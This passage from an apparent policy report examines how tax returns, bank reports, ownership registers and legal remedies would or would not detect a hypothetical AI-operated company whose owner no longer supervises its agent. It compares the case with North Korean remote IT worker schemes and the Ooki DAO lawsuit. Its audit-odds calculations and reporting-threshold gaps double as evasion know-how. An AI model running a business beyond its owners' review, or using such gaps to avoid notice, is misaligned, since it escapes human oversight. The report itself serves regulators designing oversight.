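Stablecoins weaken the argument but don't defeat it. Marino and Juels explain that regulation concentrates on exchanges and companies that hold customers' keys, because that is where cryptocurrency meets the rest of the economy and governments can exert control. Stablecoin issuers can also freeze tokens. But Marino and Juels expect that people will need exchanges less as stablecoins become more widely accepted.

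If an agent earns $50,000 a month in USDC and spends all of it on computing from a seller that accepts USDC, it never needs an exchange. If the seller later converts the money into dollars, the exchange will identify the seller, not the agent's owner.

That business has accumulated nothing. If it saved the money instead, it would have $1.8 million after three years. It could spend that on more computing, but to buy a warehouse, hire employees or buy shares in listed companies, it would usually need a legal owner, and often a bank or broker that identifies its customers. Most ways of using a large balance to influence the physical economy therefore lead to a named person. But this could happen years after the money began to accumulate, whereas a bank identifies its customers when they open an account.

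### An identified owner who pays no attention

An owner who never looks at the business can satisfy the bank and the IRS, as the pessimists fear, and the payment systems are not much stricter. AP2's records can show what an owner saw and signed, but not that she thought about it. She can also sign limits as wide as she likes. Stripe's customers decide when a payment needs human approval, and Rain's bakery owner could have set her threshold at $5,000 instead of $1,500.

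Owners do have a financial reason to monitor their agents, because they bear the loss when an irreversible payment goes to the wrong wallet. Coinbase recommends spending limits for this reason. Those limits also make it safer to stop monitoring, since the bakery owner can lose no more than she put in the vault. Ant's promise to cover an agent's errors reduces the owner's risk even more.

The limits in these products apply to money going out, so they protect an owner from an agent that spends too much, which is the risk most customers worry about. Rain's vaults can also receive money, and the bakery owner's rules would not require her approval if the balance grew from $5,000 to $500,000.

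## What tax and bank reports would show about an AI-operated firm

Larkspur LLC is a hypothetical Florida company that sells bookkeeping software. An AI agent writes the code, sets the prices and answers the 20,000 customers, who each pay $12.50 a month by card. Larkspur takes in $3 million a year and makes a profit of $1.2 million after costs of $1.8 million. Ana Ruiz, its only member and owner of record, chose to have it taxed as a corporation. She passed every identity check when she opened the accounts, but last spring she stopped reading the agent's weekly reports.

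Larkspur breaks no law and declares all its income. The table lists the main reports that could mention it in 2026.

| Report | From whom, to whom | Threshold | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1099-K | Card processor to the IRS | None for card payments | Larkspur's name and tax number, $3 million, 240,000 payments |
| Form 1099-NEC | Business customers to the IRS | $2,000 a year | Usually nothing, since most payments to corporations are exempt |
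| Federal income tax return | Larkspur to the IRS | None | $3 million in sales, $252,000 in tax, Ruiz as owner |
| Sales tax return | Larkspur to each state where it must register | Often $100,000 of sales in the state | Sales and tax in that state |
| Annual report | Larkspur to Florida | None | An address and one person with authority to manage |
| Currency transaction report | Bank to FinCEN | Over $10,000 in cash in a day | Nothing, since Larkspur handles no cash |
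| Form 8300 | A business that receives cash, to the IRS and FinCEN | Over $10,000 | Nothing |
| Suspicious activity report | Bank to FinCEN | $5,000, plus grounds for suspicion | Probably nothing |

Most of the reports that mention Larkspur give a name and an amount. None requires anyone to state whether a human makes the company's decisions.

### Inside the forms

Form 1099-K is an information return, a report that a payer or platform sends to the tax authority about money paid to someone else. It covers payments by card and through payment apps and online marketplaces, according to the IRS's *Form 1099-K FAQs general information*. Card payments have no reporting minimum, according to the IRS's *Form 1099-K FAQs common situations*. Even one cent must be reported, according to *IRS updates OBBBA new reporting thresholds*, by the accounting firm RSM. The processor reports Larkspur's monthly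 sales but doesn't name the customers.

Apps and marketplaces report much less. They have to file Form 1099-K only if a seller both receives more than $20,000 and makes more than 200 transactions in a year, a threshold that Congress restored in 2025 (IRS, 2025). If an agent completed 150 freelance jobs at $2,000 each, it would bring in $300,000, and the marketplace would not have to send the form to the IRS, although some states set lower thresholds. The owner would still owe tax on the money.

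The clearest sign that software runs Larkspur is probably its bill for using AI models. Larkspur files no information return for these payments because the suppliers are corporations. If the bill is $400,000 a year, that amount goes under "other deductions" on the tax return, with an attached list. An examiner who read the list would see large computing costs, which are normal for a software company.

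Form 1125-E comes close to recording who does a corporation's work. Corporations with receipts of $500,000 or more that deduct officers' pay must use it to list those officers and the "percent of time devoted to business" by each. Ruiz takes no salary, so Larkspur has no officer pay to deduct and doesn't file the form. If she took a salary and truthfully reported 1 percent, the IRS might ask whether her pay was too high for so little work, but it would have no tax reason to ask who did the rest.

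Sales tax returns would contain even less information. If Larkspur's customers are distributed in proportion to population, it sells about $115,000 a year in Pennsylvania, which taxes online software and requires sellers to register once their annual sales there reach $100,000. Larkspur's return would show Pennsylvania that amount and the tax due. In Washington State, which has similar rules, its sales of about $70,000 would fall below the threshold.

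The annual report that a company files in Florida is public and names at least one person with authority to manage the company. That person need not own any of it. In 2022, few US jurisdictions required companies to disclose their beneficial owners, according to the notice that introduced the federal ownership register (Federal Register, 2022).

The bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when money looks linked to crime, or when a transaction is unusual for the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. Larkspur receives steady payouts from a card processor, averaging about $8,200 a day. If sales tripled in a month, the bank's software might flag the account, but an analyst would then find a popular new product and happy customers, which is a reasonable explanation whether a human or an agent designed the product.

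The IRS's *Compliance presence* describes how the agency's computers match information returns to tax returns to find differences. In the 2025 fiscal year, the IRS closed 987,460 cases in which people seemed to have reported too little, and 592,773 in which it prepared a return for someone who had apparently filed none. If Larkspur declared $2.4 million while its processor reported $3 million, it could expect questions. But Larkspur declares the full $3 million, so these checks, which work best against hidden income, would find almost nothing.

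### The register of beneficial owners

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. The Act created a register at FinCEN that was open to investigators but not to the public. The reporting rule, which took effect in January 2024, would have required Larkspur to give its name, tax number and state of formation. Cadwalader's *Redline of 31 CFR Part 1010* (2025), a marked-up copy of the rule, shows that companies also had to report each beneficial owner's full legal name, birth date and address. Newly formed companies had to report the same details about the people who filed their founding papers.

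The register defined a beneficial owner as any individual who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of a company or who "directly or indirectly" exercised substantial control over it. Dorsey & Whitney's *FinCEN Issues Final Regulations* (2022) explains that this was broader than the rule for banks because it covered everyone with authority over major decisions. A bank needs the name of only one such person. Larkspur's agent would not have appeared on the register, because it is not an individual. But a developer who could change the agent's instructions, and so determine what Larkspur did, might have had to be listed with Ruiz.

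The register would have been suited to tracking AI-operated businesses in two other ways. It exempted large companies only if they had more than 20 full-time employees in the US, more than $5 million in US sales and a US office, so a company without employees would have stayed on the register however rich it became. Companies also had to report a change of beneficial owner within 30 days. If the founder of one of Bayern's memberless companies withdrew, the company would have had to find someone else to name.

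FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule published on 26 March, exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners. The Treasury reasoned that most of these companies were small, legitimate businesses and that their reports would not be "highly useful" to investigators. FinCEN had earlier estimated that the first reports would cost companies $21.7 billion in labour. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses*, issued on behalf of 26 states that opposed the Act, put the number of businesses covered at 32.6 million, which implies a labour cost of about $670 per business.

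The final rule of August 2026 made the exemption permanent, but only by regulation, and the Corporate Transparency Act itself is still law. In December 2025 a federal appeals court held that Congress had the power to pass the Act, because a law that in effect prohibits anonymous business dealings regulates economic activity, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality Of Corporate Transparency Act*. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Act (Pinner 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*). The government has acknowledged in court that a later administration could end the exemptions, according to the National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update*.

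Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued the Treasury and FinCEN on 27 October 2026 to end the exemptions from the Corporate Transparency Act. They argue that an agency may not cancel a law by exempting more than 99.9 percent of the companies it covers, according to the National Law Review's *States Challenge FinCEN’s Corporate Transparency Act Exemptions*. More than 32 million companies had to report under the original rule and fewer than 30,000 do now, according to the complaint as cited in Land Line's *BOI reporting*. The states add that a foreign company can avoid reporting by setting up an American subsidiary.

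The states seem to have a good argument. The Act lets the Treasury exempt a "class of entities", but Congress is unlikely to have meant nearly all entities. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026), also thinks the case should cast doubt on FinCEN's power to reverse the Act almost entirely.

The states might win too late to save the data already collected. According to their complaint, FinCEN plans to delete it by 10 February 2027, and they have asked the court to stop the deletion. It is unclear whether the deletion has begun, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. US companies do not have to report while the case continues.

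States have not filled the gap. New York passed its own ownership-reporting law for LLCs but tied its definitions to the federal ones. The governor vetoed a bill in December 2025 that would have changed this, so the law covers only LLCs formed abroad, as Thompson Hine's *New York LLC Transparency Act Narrowed to Apply Only to Non-U.S. LLCs* explains.

### Directors in Britain and platforms in the EU

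Every UK company must have at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House, the national company register. Existing directors and people who control more than 25 percent of a company were given a year to do the same. Anyone can look up their names for free.

Britain's Companies Act 2006 also requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so a director who approved whatever an agent proposed without reading it might breach that duty. But directors owe the duty to the company, and usually only the company or its shareholders can enforce it. If Ruiz were the sole director and shareholder of a British Larkspur, there would usually be no one else to enforce it against her. The identity check would prove that she exists and agreed to be a director, but not that she reviews what the agent proposes.

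The EU gets more of its information from platforms. Since 2023, a directive known as DAC7 has required online marketplaces to report their sellers' names, addresses, tax numbers and quarterly earnings. Tax authorities share the data across borders. Sellers of goods are exempt if they make fewer than 30 sales totalling no more than €2,000 in a year, but sellers of services have no such exemption. The freelancer with 150 jobs, who could escape Form 1099-K, would therefore normally appear in an EU report.

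DAC7 defines a personal service as work performed by "one or more individuals", so an owner could argue that jobs done entirely by an AI agent fall outside the definition. Tax authorities would probably resist that reading, but the wording gives owners a reason to have the agent do all the work, since that strengthens their case for not being reported. Larkspur would fall outside the directive anyway, because it sells through its own website.

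### One firm among 13.7 million

The IRS's *Data Book, 2025* (2026) shows how easily a company like Larkspur could go unnoticed. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agency received about 4.5 billion information returns, as well as 13.7 million income tax returns from corporations and partnerships. The second figure excludes sole proprietors and most single-member LLCs. The IRS closed 497,621 audits of all kinds that year, most of them by mail.

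FinCEN has a similar volume problem. In fiscal 2023 it received about 4.6 million SARs and 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions. Even if a bank filed a SAR about Larkspur, an investigator might never read it.

Audit rates depend heavily on a firm's size. Tax year 2021 is the most recent year for which the IRS's time to start an audit has mostly run out.

| Corporation's assets | Returns filed for 2021 | Share audited |
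|---|---|---|
| $1 million to $5 million | 176,971 | 0.5% |
| $10 million to $50 million | 42,316 | 1.1% |
| $100 million to $250 million | 7,394 | 3.5% |
| $1 billion to $5 billion | 2,973 | 5.7% |
| $20 billion or more | 512 | 35.9% |

Larkspur keeps $948,000 a year after federal tax, so if it pays nothing out, it will enter the first of these groups in its second year. If it stayed in that group, at an audit rate of 0.5 percent a year, it would have about a 95 percent chance of avoiding an audit for the next ten years. Of the 731 audits in the group that the IRS had closed, 347 led to no change in the return.

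Audit rates have also fallen. For tax year 2017, the IRS audited 4 percent of corporations with $10 million to $50 million in assets and 64 percent of those with $20 billion or more. Partnerships and S corporations, whose owners report the profits on their own tax returns, are now the least likely to face an audit, at about 0.1 percent.

Suppose the IRS searched for AI-operated businesses anyway. If there were 1,000 of them among the 13.7 million, and an automated screen caught 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others, it would flag 900 AI-operated businesses and about 137,000 ordinary ones. About one flag in 150 would be correct. Checking them all would take more than a quarter as many investigations as the audits the IRS conducts in a year.

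A better screen might look for firms with high sales and no payroll, since the IRS also receives employment tax returns. Larkspur has no employees, but many profitable one-person software companies don't either. The growing number of solo founders who use agents for part of their work would also make it harder to find those who have stopped supervising their agents.

### A firm that has become large

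A very large AI-operated firm would be easier to identify. About 5,100 corporations reported assets of $1 billion or more for tax year 2023, so the same screen would flag only about 51 of them by mistake, few enough for investigators to check by hand. A billion-dollar company without employees would also be so unusual that competitors, lenders or journalists would probably ask about it before the IRS did.

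The tax system alone might take a long time to react. If Larkspur's assets doubled every year from $1 million to $512 million, it would file ten returns. At the 2021 audit rates for companies of each size, and treating each year as independent, it would have about a 13 percent chance of being audited at least once. The IRS puts its effort where it expects the most unpaid tax, so a company that pays what it owes is a poor target at any size. According to Morgan Lewis' *Corporate Audits Remain High Impact Despite Lower Audit Counts* (2026), a relatively small number of corporate audits produced nearly half of the additional tax that examiners recommended in fiscal 2025.

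An auditor who did visit would check income and deductions. Ruiz might be unable to explain how her own software worked, and the auditor might guess why. But her inattention would not change the tax owed. Federal law also keeps tax returns confidential, with limited exceptions, so the auditor generally could not share this with an agency worried about AI.

Other reporting rules for large businesses depend on what a company does. If Larkspur sold shares to the public, it would have to publish its accounts. If it bought another company for more than about $130 million, it would usually have to notify the antitrust authorities first. A privately owned company that grew by reinvesting in its own products could avoid both requirements, so the public might know that Larkspur was successful without knowing how much money it had.

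Larkspur has tax records, as the optimists expect, but no one has a reason to act on them, which fits the pessimists' view. A business is most likely to go unnoticed when it is small, which is also when it matters least. The two expectations really conflict only over companies worth perhaps ten million to several hundred million dollars.

### Identifiers for agents

Researchers and regulators have suggested several ways to make AI agents easier to see. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024). An identifier would accompany an agent's actions and let others look up facts about the agent, such as who deployed it. Hadfield also calls for registration in an essay on invisible agents.

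Agent identifiers would work best when Larkspur's agent deals directly with another party. A supplier could check the identifier before accepting an order, and a court could use it to trace a broken contract to Ruiz. Identifiers would help less with tracking the money Larkspur accumulates, because customers pay the company by card and the card processor never deals with the agent. The processor would have to ask Larkspur which agents it used and include the answer in a report.

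A register of agents would need a rule for counting them. The agent Fortune Cat launched 371 short-lived copies of itself, and a business might replace its AI model every few months. Entries would change less often if the register listed each business and its accountable principal instead of each copy. In either case, dishonest owners would not register unless banks, platforms and suppliers refused to deal with agents that had no identifier.

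### Disclosure duties

Some laws already require disclosure to customers. California prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something online, and the EU's AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Larkspur could comply with one sentence in its chat window. Its 20,000 customers would learn that software answers their questions, as it does at many companies with human managers, but not that nobody supervises the software.

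Requiring companies to tell an authority that an AI system runs them would be more useful. US tax returns already include a yes-or-no question about digital assets, which the IRS added because it thought people were failing to report cryptocurrency. A similar question could ask whether an AI system makes most of a company's operating decisions without human review. It would cost little, and a false answer could be a crime.

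The difficulty is the definition. Ruiz might open one report a month, approve everything in it and answer that she reviews the agent's decisions. An attentive owner who lets an agent set prices within narrow limits might answer yes to be safe. The IRS's list would then include careful owners and miss careless ones. A factual question would be harder to evade, such as who can shut the agent down and when that person last changed or rejected one of its decisions. Delaware's AICs would have to keep records that could be used to check the answer, but Larkspur does not have to.

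### Identity checks by cloud providers

An AI agent paid only in stablecoins can do business without a company or a bank account, but it still needs computers to run on. Identity checks by cloud providers could therefore cover businesses that never appear on a Form 1099-K. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, because it was concerned about foreign hackers and the training of powerful AI models abroad.

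That rule would not cover Larkspur, which is American. If Congress extended it to domestic customers, the cloud company would record Ruiz's name, as the bank already has. The check would be more useful for an agent like Automaton, whose developers advertise servers that require no identity check. But such a provider could rent computers under its own name and resell access to them, and an agent small enough to run on a home computer would not need a provider.

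### Asking again when a company grows

Existing checks collect information about people when a company is new, but rarely afterwards. A rule could address this by requiring corporations above a certain size to name a human with substantial control and have that person confirm, once a year, what they had reviewed. About 79,000 of nearly 1.6 million corporations reported assets of $10 million or more for tax year 2023. At the $670 per company implied by FinCEN's old estimate, their first reports would cost about $53 million, compared with $21.7 billion for the full register. Including partnerships and S corporations would raise the total, as would asking more detailed questions.

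Owners could stay below the threshold by splitting a business among several companies. Ruiz could run a hundred LLCs with $3 million in sales each, or $300 million in total, without any of them reaching it. To prevent this, the rule would have to combine the sales of all the companies that one person controls. Ruiz would need at least a hundred days to get the tax numbers, and the IRS would have her name on every application. The FinCEN register would have let investigators outside the IRS link her companies with a single search for her name.

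## Hidden workers who sold real services: North Korea's remote IT staff

Larkspur is hypothetical, and its chance of escaping notice is only a calculation. The nearest real precedent involves people rather than AI systems. For years, thousands of North Korean programmers have taken remote jobs with foreign companies under other people's names, done real work and sent most of their pay to their government.

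The jobs would break the rules even if the workers gave their real names. A UN resolution required member states, by December 2019, to send home almost all North Koreans earning income on their territory. Investigators therefore had strong reasons to look for these workers. The time it took to find them gives some idea of how well hidden sellers of real services can avoid attention.

### How much they earn

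A UN panel of experts estimated that about 3,000 IT workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea brought in between $250 million and $600 million a year, according to the Radio Free Asia article *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year*. That works out to $62,500 to $150,000 per worker.

That panel no longer exists, and eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, now monitor the sanctions together as the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that the workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. The US Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (March 2026) puts the figure at nearly $800 million.

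The number of workers is even less certain. In 2023 the UN panel estimated that 3,000 to 10,000 were abroad. The MSMT counted 1,000 to 2,000 abroad in early 2025, most of them in China, and another 450 to 1,200 in North Korea. Some of the drop is probably real, because many workers went home during and after the pandemic, but the MSMT describes its count as conservative.

The MSMT's figures do not fit together well. It says the average worker earns about $10,000 a month. At that rate, 1,450 to 3,200 workers would earn $174 million to $384 million a year, and even the higher total barely reaches the bottom of the MSMT's range for 2024. Either the workers earn much more than the reported average, or there are many more of them than eleven governments have found.

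The FBI, the Treasury and the State Department publicly warned companies about these workers in May 2022. More than three years later, governments with large intelligence services could still estimate the scheme's income only to within a factor of about two. Nobody is searching nearly as hard for AI-operated businesses.

### One scheme from hiring to sentencing

In April 2026 a federal court in Boston sentenced two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, to prison for helping North Koreans get remote IT jobs. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the workers used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies, including many in the Fortune 500, from about 2021 until October 2024. The jobs brought in more than $5 million.

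That averages about $50,000 per company, perhaps half a year's pay for one programmer. No employer would have seen an unusual sum.

The two men also set up companies, including Hopana Tech LLC, Tony WKJ LLC and Independent Lab LLC, and opened financial accounts for them. The companies had no employees and did no business of their own, but their accounts received millions of dollars from the employers. Much of that money then went overseas.

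At least one of the men does not seem to have hidden his ownership of his company. Kejia Wang goes by Tony, according to *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026), so Tony WKJ LLC appears to carry his nickname and initials. He could have truthfully told a bank who owned it. The main lie was to the employers, about who was doing the work.

Investigators searched eight places in three states in October 2024 and seized more than 70 laptops and other devices. In June 2025, prosecutors announced charges, and investigators seized 29 financial accounts. Kejia Wang received nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang more than seven and a half. Eight other defendants are still at large.

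The government recovered little of the money. The court ordered the two men to forfeit the $600,000 they had received in fees, and Kejia Wang to pay another $29,236 in restitution. By the day of the announcement, the two men had handed over $400,000 of the forfeited money. The 29 accounts held only tens of thousands of dollars. Even if the money in the accounts was separate from the $400,000, the government had recovered at most a tenth of the $5 million, and most of that was the two men's fees. Legal fees, network repairs and other damage had cost the employers at least $3 million.

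### Three cases compared

The case of Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman sentenced in 2025 to eight and a half years in prison, was larger. She helped workers get jobs at 309 US companies, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The scheme ran from October 2020 to October 2023 (Apostol, *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme*, 2025) and ended around the time investigators searched her home and seized more than 90 laptops.

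The newest case became public in October 2026, when federal prosecutors in Ohio charged 14 people (Otto, 2026, *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*). Investigators had also searched more than 40 homes in Texas that September and seized 187 devices (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*), though it is unclear whether the searches and the charges are connected. Police have arrested only two of the accused so far.

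| Case | Period | US employers | Earned | Average per employer | Court-ordered payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman | 2020–2023 | 309 | over $17 million | $55,000 | $461,406 |
| Wang and Wang | 2021–2024 | over 100 | over $5 million | $50,000 | $629,236 |
| Ohio indictment | 2019–2026 | about 70 | over $3 million | $43,000 | no verdict yet |

Chapman's payments were less than 3 percent of what the scheme earned. According to Fortune (2025), $284,000 of those payments was money she had not yet passed on to the North Koreans, and the rest equals what she had charged them.

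The three schemes together earned about $25 million over seven years, or 3 to 7 percent of what the MSMT estimates all the workers earned in 2024 alone. Courts have sentenced other helpers too, and some of the workers' employers were outside the United States, but a large part of the income has probably never come up in any prosecution.

### How investigators found them

When the Justice Department announced the Wang sentences, it did not say how investigators first learned of the scheme, and the IRS did not say so in Chapman's case either. Officials' comments about their methods mostly point to help from employers and security companies. When it announced the Ohio charges, the Justice Department (2026) quoted Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, calling close coordination with the private sector "central to this operation".

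The MSMT gives some examples. In spring 2024 the security firm Mandiant spotted two suspected workers applying for software jobs, one of which required a US security clearance. Later that year, one worker was using at least 12 identities to look for jobs in Europe and the United States. Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, identified a related group in 2023, and evidence of it came to light by accident in files on the code-sharing site GitHub. Upwork also supplied information for the MSMT's report. These firms looked at job applications, computers and accounts rather than applying financial controls.

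Some workers attracted attention by committing further crimes. One worker in the Wang scheme took export-controlled files from a California defence contractor. Since late 2024, Mandiant has seen more workers threaten to release a company's data after it fired them. A company is likely to call the FBI over such a threat, but has no reason to if it is simply getting decent code for its money.

Governments also used intelligence and tips. Much of the MSMT's report rests on unpublished information from its members. They had shared some of it with China in 2024, including the names of people there who supported the IT work. In April 2026 the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about the Wang defendants still at large and one suspected worker.

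Tax records could in principle have exposed these schemes. In Chapman's case, much of the pay was reported to the IRS and the Social Security Administration under the names of real Americans. If those people left the wages off their own tax returns because they had never earned them, the IRS's computers would find a mismatch. The IRS's criminal investigators worked on the case with the FBI, so such a mismatch may have helped. But the IRS describes the false records as part of the harm and does not say they led to the discovery.

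Banks and payment companies are the hardest to assess because suspicious activity reports are confidential. A bank could have started any of these investigations without a press release mentioning it. The length of the schemes is better evidence, since it means that any early report by a bank did not stop them quickly. Employers paid wages into Chapman's own accounts, and the scheme lasted three years. The accounts of the Wangs' companies took in millions of dollars although the companies had no business.

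Financial controls have been more useful once investigators had identified the people involved. The Treasury traced about $2.5 million that a Vietnamese businessman had converted into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025, and sanctioned him. In October 2026 it sanctioned ten more people and a Russia-based organisation. One was a Russian intermediary who had converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency since January 2025, according to CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme*. Six others were workers who had together earned more than $750,000 since 2025, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Sanctions Facilitators Of North Korean IT Worker Schemes Targeting Businesses* (2026). Much of the money in these cases had already changed hands by the time the Treasury imposed sanctions.

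### What an honest owner changes

The Wangs pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and Kejia Wang also pleaded guilty to conspiring to commit identity theft. These charges depended on the false identities. Ana Ruiz, who owns Larkspur, uses no false identities. Her customers know which company they are paying, no stranger is falsely recorded as earning wages, and no sanctions forbid her to sell software. An investigator who learned that an AI agent ran the whole company would still have no offence to charge her with.

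The same goes for the checks that the MSMT recommends to employers. It advises them to confirm that a worker's bank details match the identity documents, and to be suspicious of requests to pay someone under a different name. Both checks detect mismatched names, and Larkspur has no mismatch to detect.

The North Korean case therefore supports the pessimists fairly strongly. Three known schemes lasted three years or longer, even though the workers gave investigators more to find, and more reason to look, than an honestly owned AI business would.

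The comparison is closer if an AI-operated business sells labour instead of a product. An owner who promises a client a human programmer and then gives the job to an AI agent is also lying about who does the work, and a prosecutor might treat that as fraud. The owner could avoid the problem by promising only the finished work, if the client and the marketplace's rules allow it.

The workers also had help that most AI-operated businesses would lack. North Korea trained them, assigned them managers and set monthly quotas, usually at least $10,000 per worker. Broker networks in several countries moved the money. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), an analysis on a website about North Korea, argues that this financial organisation makes the work so persistent, and that treating the work as a branch of hacking obscures this.

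They were also human, which mattered because employers hold interviews. But the workers increasingly pay others to do the interviews for them. Greig reports that in October 2026 the FBI warned that they were paying Americans to appear on camera, attend meetings and even give fingerprints. An AI agent would need similar help to get a salaried job, but not to sell software by subscription, and an honest owner could attend any meeting herself.

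The FBI also found that the North Koreans increasingly subcontract the work. They take a job at a Western company, then pay a freelancer in a country such as Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it. One person's name may then be on the contract while a second person collects the pay and a third writes the code. Some employers evidently accept the code without finding out who wrote it. An AI agent could replace the freelancer at even lower cost on jobs it does well enough, though the Remote Labor Index suggests that these are still a minority.

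The precedent is weaker evidence that an AI system could accumulate capital. The North Korean government takes most of the wages, and some workers keep as little as 5 to 10 percent. The government spends at least part of the money on weapons, construction and consumer goods. The income also arrives as thousands of separate salaries, so employers and banks could notice only small parts of it. A single company that kept $800 million in its own name would be much easier to notice.

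Larkspur would also be easier to pursue. False names slowed the search for the North Koreans, and by the time investigators identified them, most of the money was abroad. Ruiz's name is on Larkspur's bank account and tax returns, and the company's profits are still in the United States. Investigators could find Ruiz and the profits within days, but forfeiture would require an offence, and Larkspur has not committed one.

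## Freezing, forfeiting and dissolving: Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash

Suppose Larkspur saves its profits for five years and has $4.74 million in the bank. An official discovers that an AI agent runs the company and that Ana Ruiz stopped paying attention long ago. The official wants to stop Larkspur from growing richer.

Several legal remedies could in principle help. An asset freeze stops anyone from moving property but does not change who owns it. Civil forfeiture is a court action against the property itself that transfers it to the state because of its link to an offence. Dissolution ends a company's legal existence. The table starts with the fastest remedy.

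| Remedy and usual speed | Who can act | Ground | Proof | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account closure (minutes) | A platform or payment company | Its terms of service | None in advance | The account, future sales and sometimes the balance |
| Freeze (minutes to days) | A bank or stablecoin issuer, by choice or under a government order | Its terms, sanctions, a warrant or a court order | None under its own terms; probable cause for a seizure warrant | Money in one account or tokens at one address |
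| Injunction or receiver (days for a temporary order, months for a final one) | A court, when a regulator or injured party sues | A violation of the law or of someone's rights | Likely success for a temporary order; usually more likely than not for a final one | The defendant's conduct and sometimes its assets |
| Civil forfeiture (months to years) | A court, when the government sues; an agency alone in some uncontested cases | An offence for which the law allows forfeiture | More likely than not | Property that came from the offence or, for some offences, helped to commit it |
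| Dissolution (months to years) | A court, when an owner, a creditor or the state applies | Fraud in forming the company, abuse of its powers, or deadlock | More likely than not | The company's existence, but not the owners' right to what is left |

Account closure would hurt Larkspur fastest. If its card processor dropped it, 20,000 customers could not pay until Larkspur found another. A platform needs little reason to close an account, and two publishing sites closed the agent sami's accounts without explanation. But closing an account does not take away money the business has already withdrawn, and a bank that closes one normally has to return the balance.

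A court could stop Larkspur from trading by issuing an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it) or by appointing a receiver to take control of its business or property, but somebody would first have to sue Larkspur. In Grupo Mexicano (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts generally may not freeze a defendant's unrelated assets before judgment just to make sure that it can pay damages, even if the plaintiff has a good case.

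Dissolving Larkspur would achieve even less. It is a Florida company, and the state's legal department can ask a court to dissolve an LLC that obtained its founding papers by fraud or keeps exceeding its legal authority. Letting an agent make the decisions is neither. If a court dissolved Larkspur anyway, Ruiz would receive the $4.74 million, less tax, and could form a new company the next day. Delaware's draft would give officials wider grounds to dissolve an AIC, but LoPucki doubted that states competing for registrations would act against ordinary companies run by algorithms.

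### Suing an organisation with no address

The remedies are harder to use against a business that has no registered form. In 2022 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), sued one such business, Ooki DAO, which ran a platform for leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes its decisions through software on a blockchain, usually by letting the holders of a token vote.

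An ordinary company, bZeroX LLC, had run the platform since 2019. Its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, controlled the platform with administrator keys that let them change the code, suspend trading and direct customers' funds. In August 2021 bZeroX gave control to the DAO, whose token holders then voted on how to use the keys. User fees went into a shared treasury. The CFTC alleged that bZeroX transferred control to make the platform "enforcement-proof".

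In September 2022 the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders and sued the DAO at the same time. Skadden's *CFTC Settles Claims* (2022) reports that the settlement required bZeroX and the founders to pay $250,000 and found the founders personally liable as members of the DAO.

A lawsuit cannot proceed until the plaintiff has served the defendant, which means formally delivering the court papers. Ooki DAO had no office, and the CFTC could not find anyone authorised to accept papers for it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022), the agency instead sent the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them in the site's discussion forum. People discussed the lawsuit in the forum, and the DAO held an informal vote on how to respond.

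The judge concluded that the DAO plainly knew about the case. As a precaution, he also made the CFTC serve Bean and Kistner, who still held tokens.

Four outside groups, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, filed briefs against the CFTC's position. They argued, among other things, that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like trying to hold "the internet" liable. The judge disagreed because people had used the keys to run this platform. The CFTC could have sued bZeroX for how it used the keys, so it could also sue the group that took them over.

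That group counted as an unincorporated association, which California law defines as two or more persons who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. For a group to qualify, fairness must also require treating it as a legal entity. The judge found that the token holders had consented, since they could have sold or given away their tokens, and that their common purpose was to govern the DAO. Even a holder who never voted was a member. The judge sided with the CFTC on fairness because the platform was allegedly operating illegally and "someone must be responsible".

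Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO. Jason Civalleri, a lawyer quoted by Blockworks, explained that anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member and might have become personally liable for the DAO's actions.

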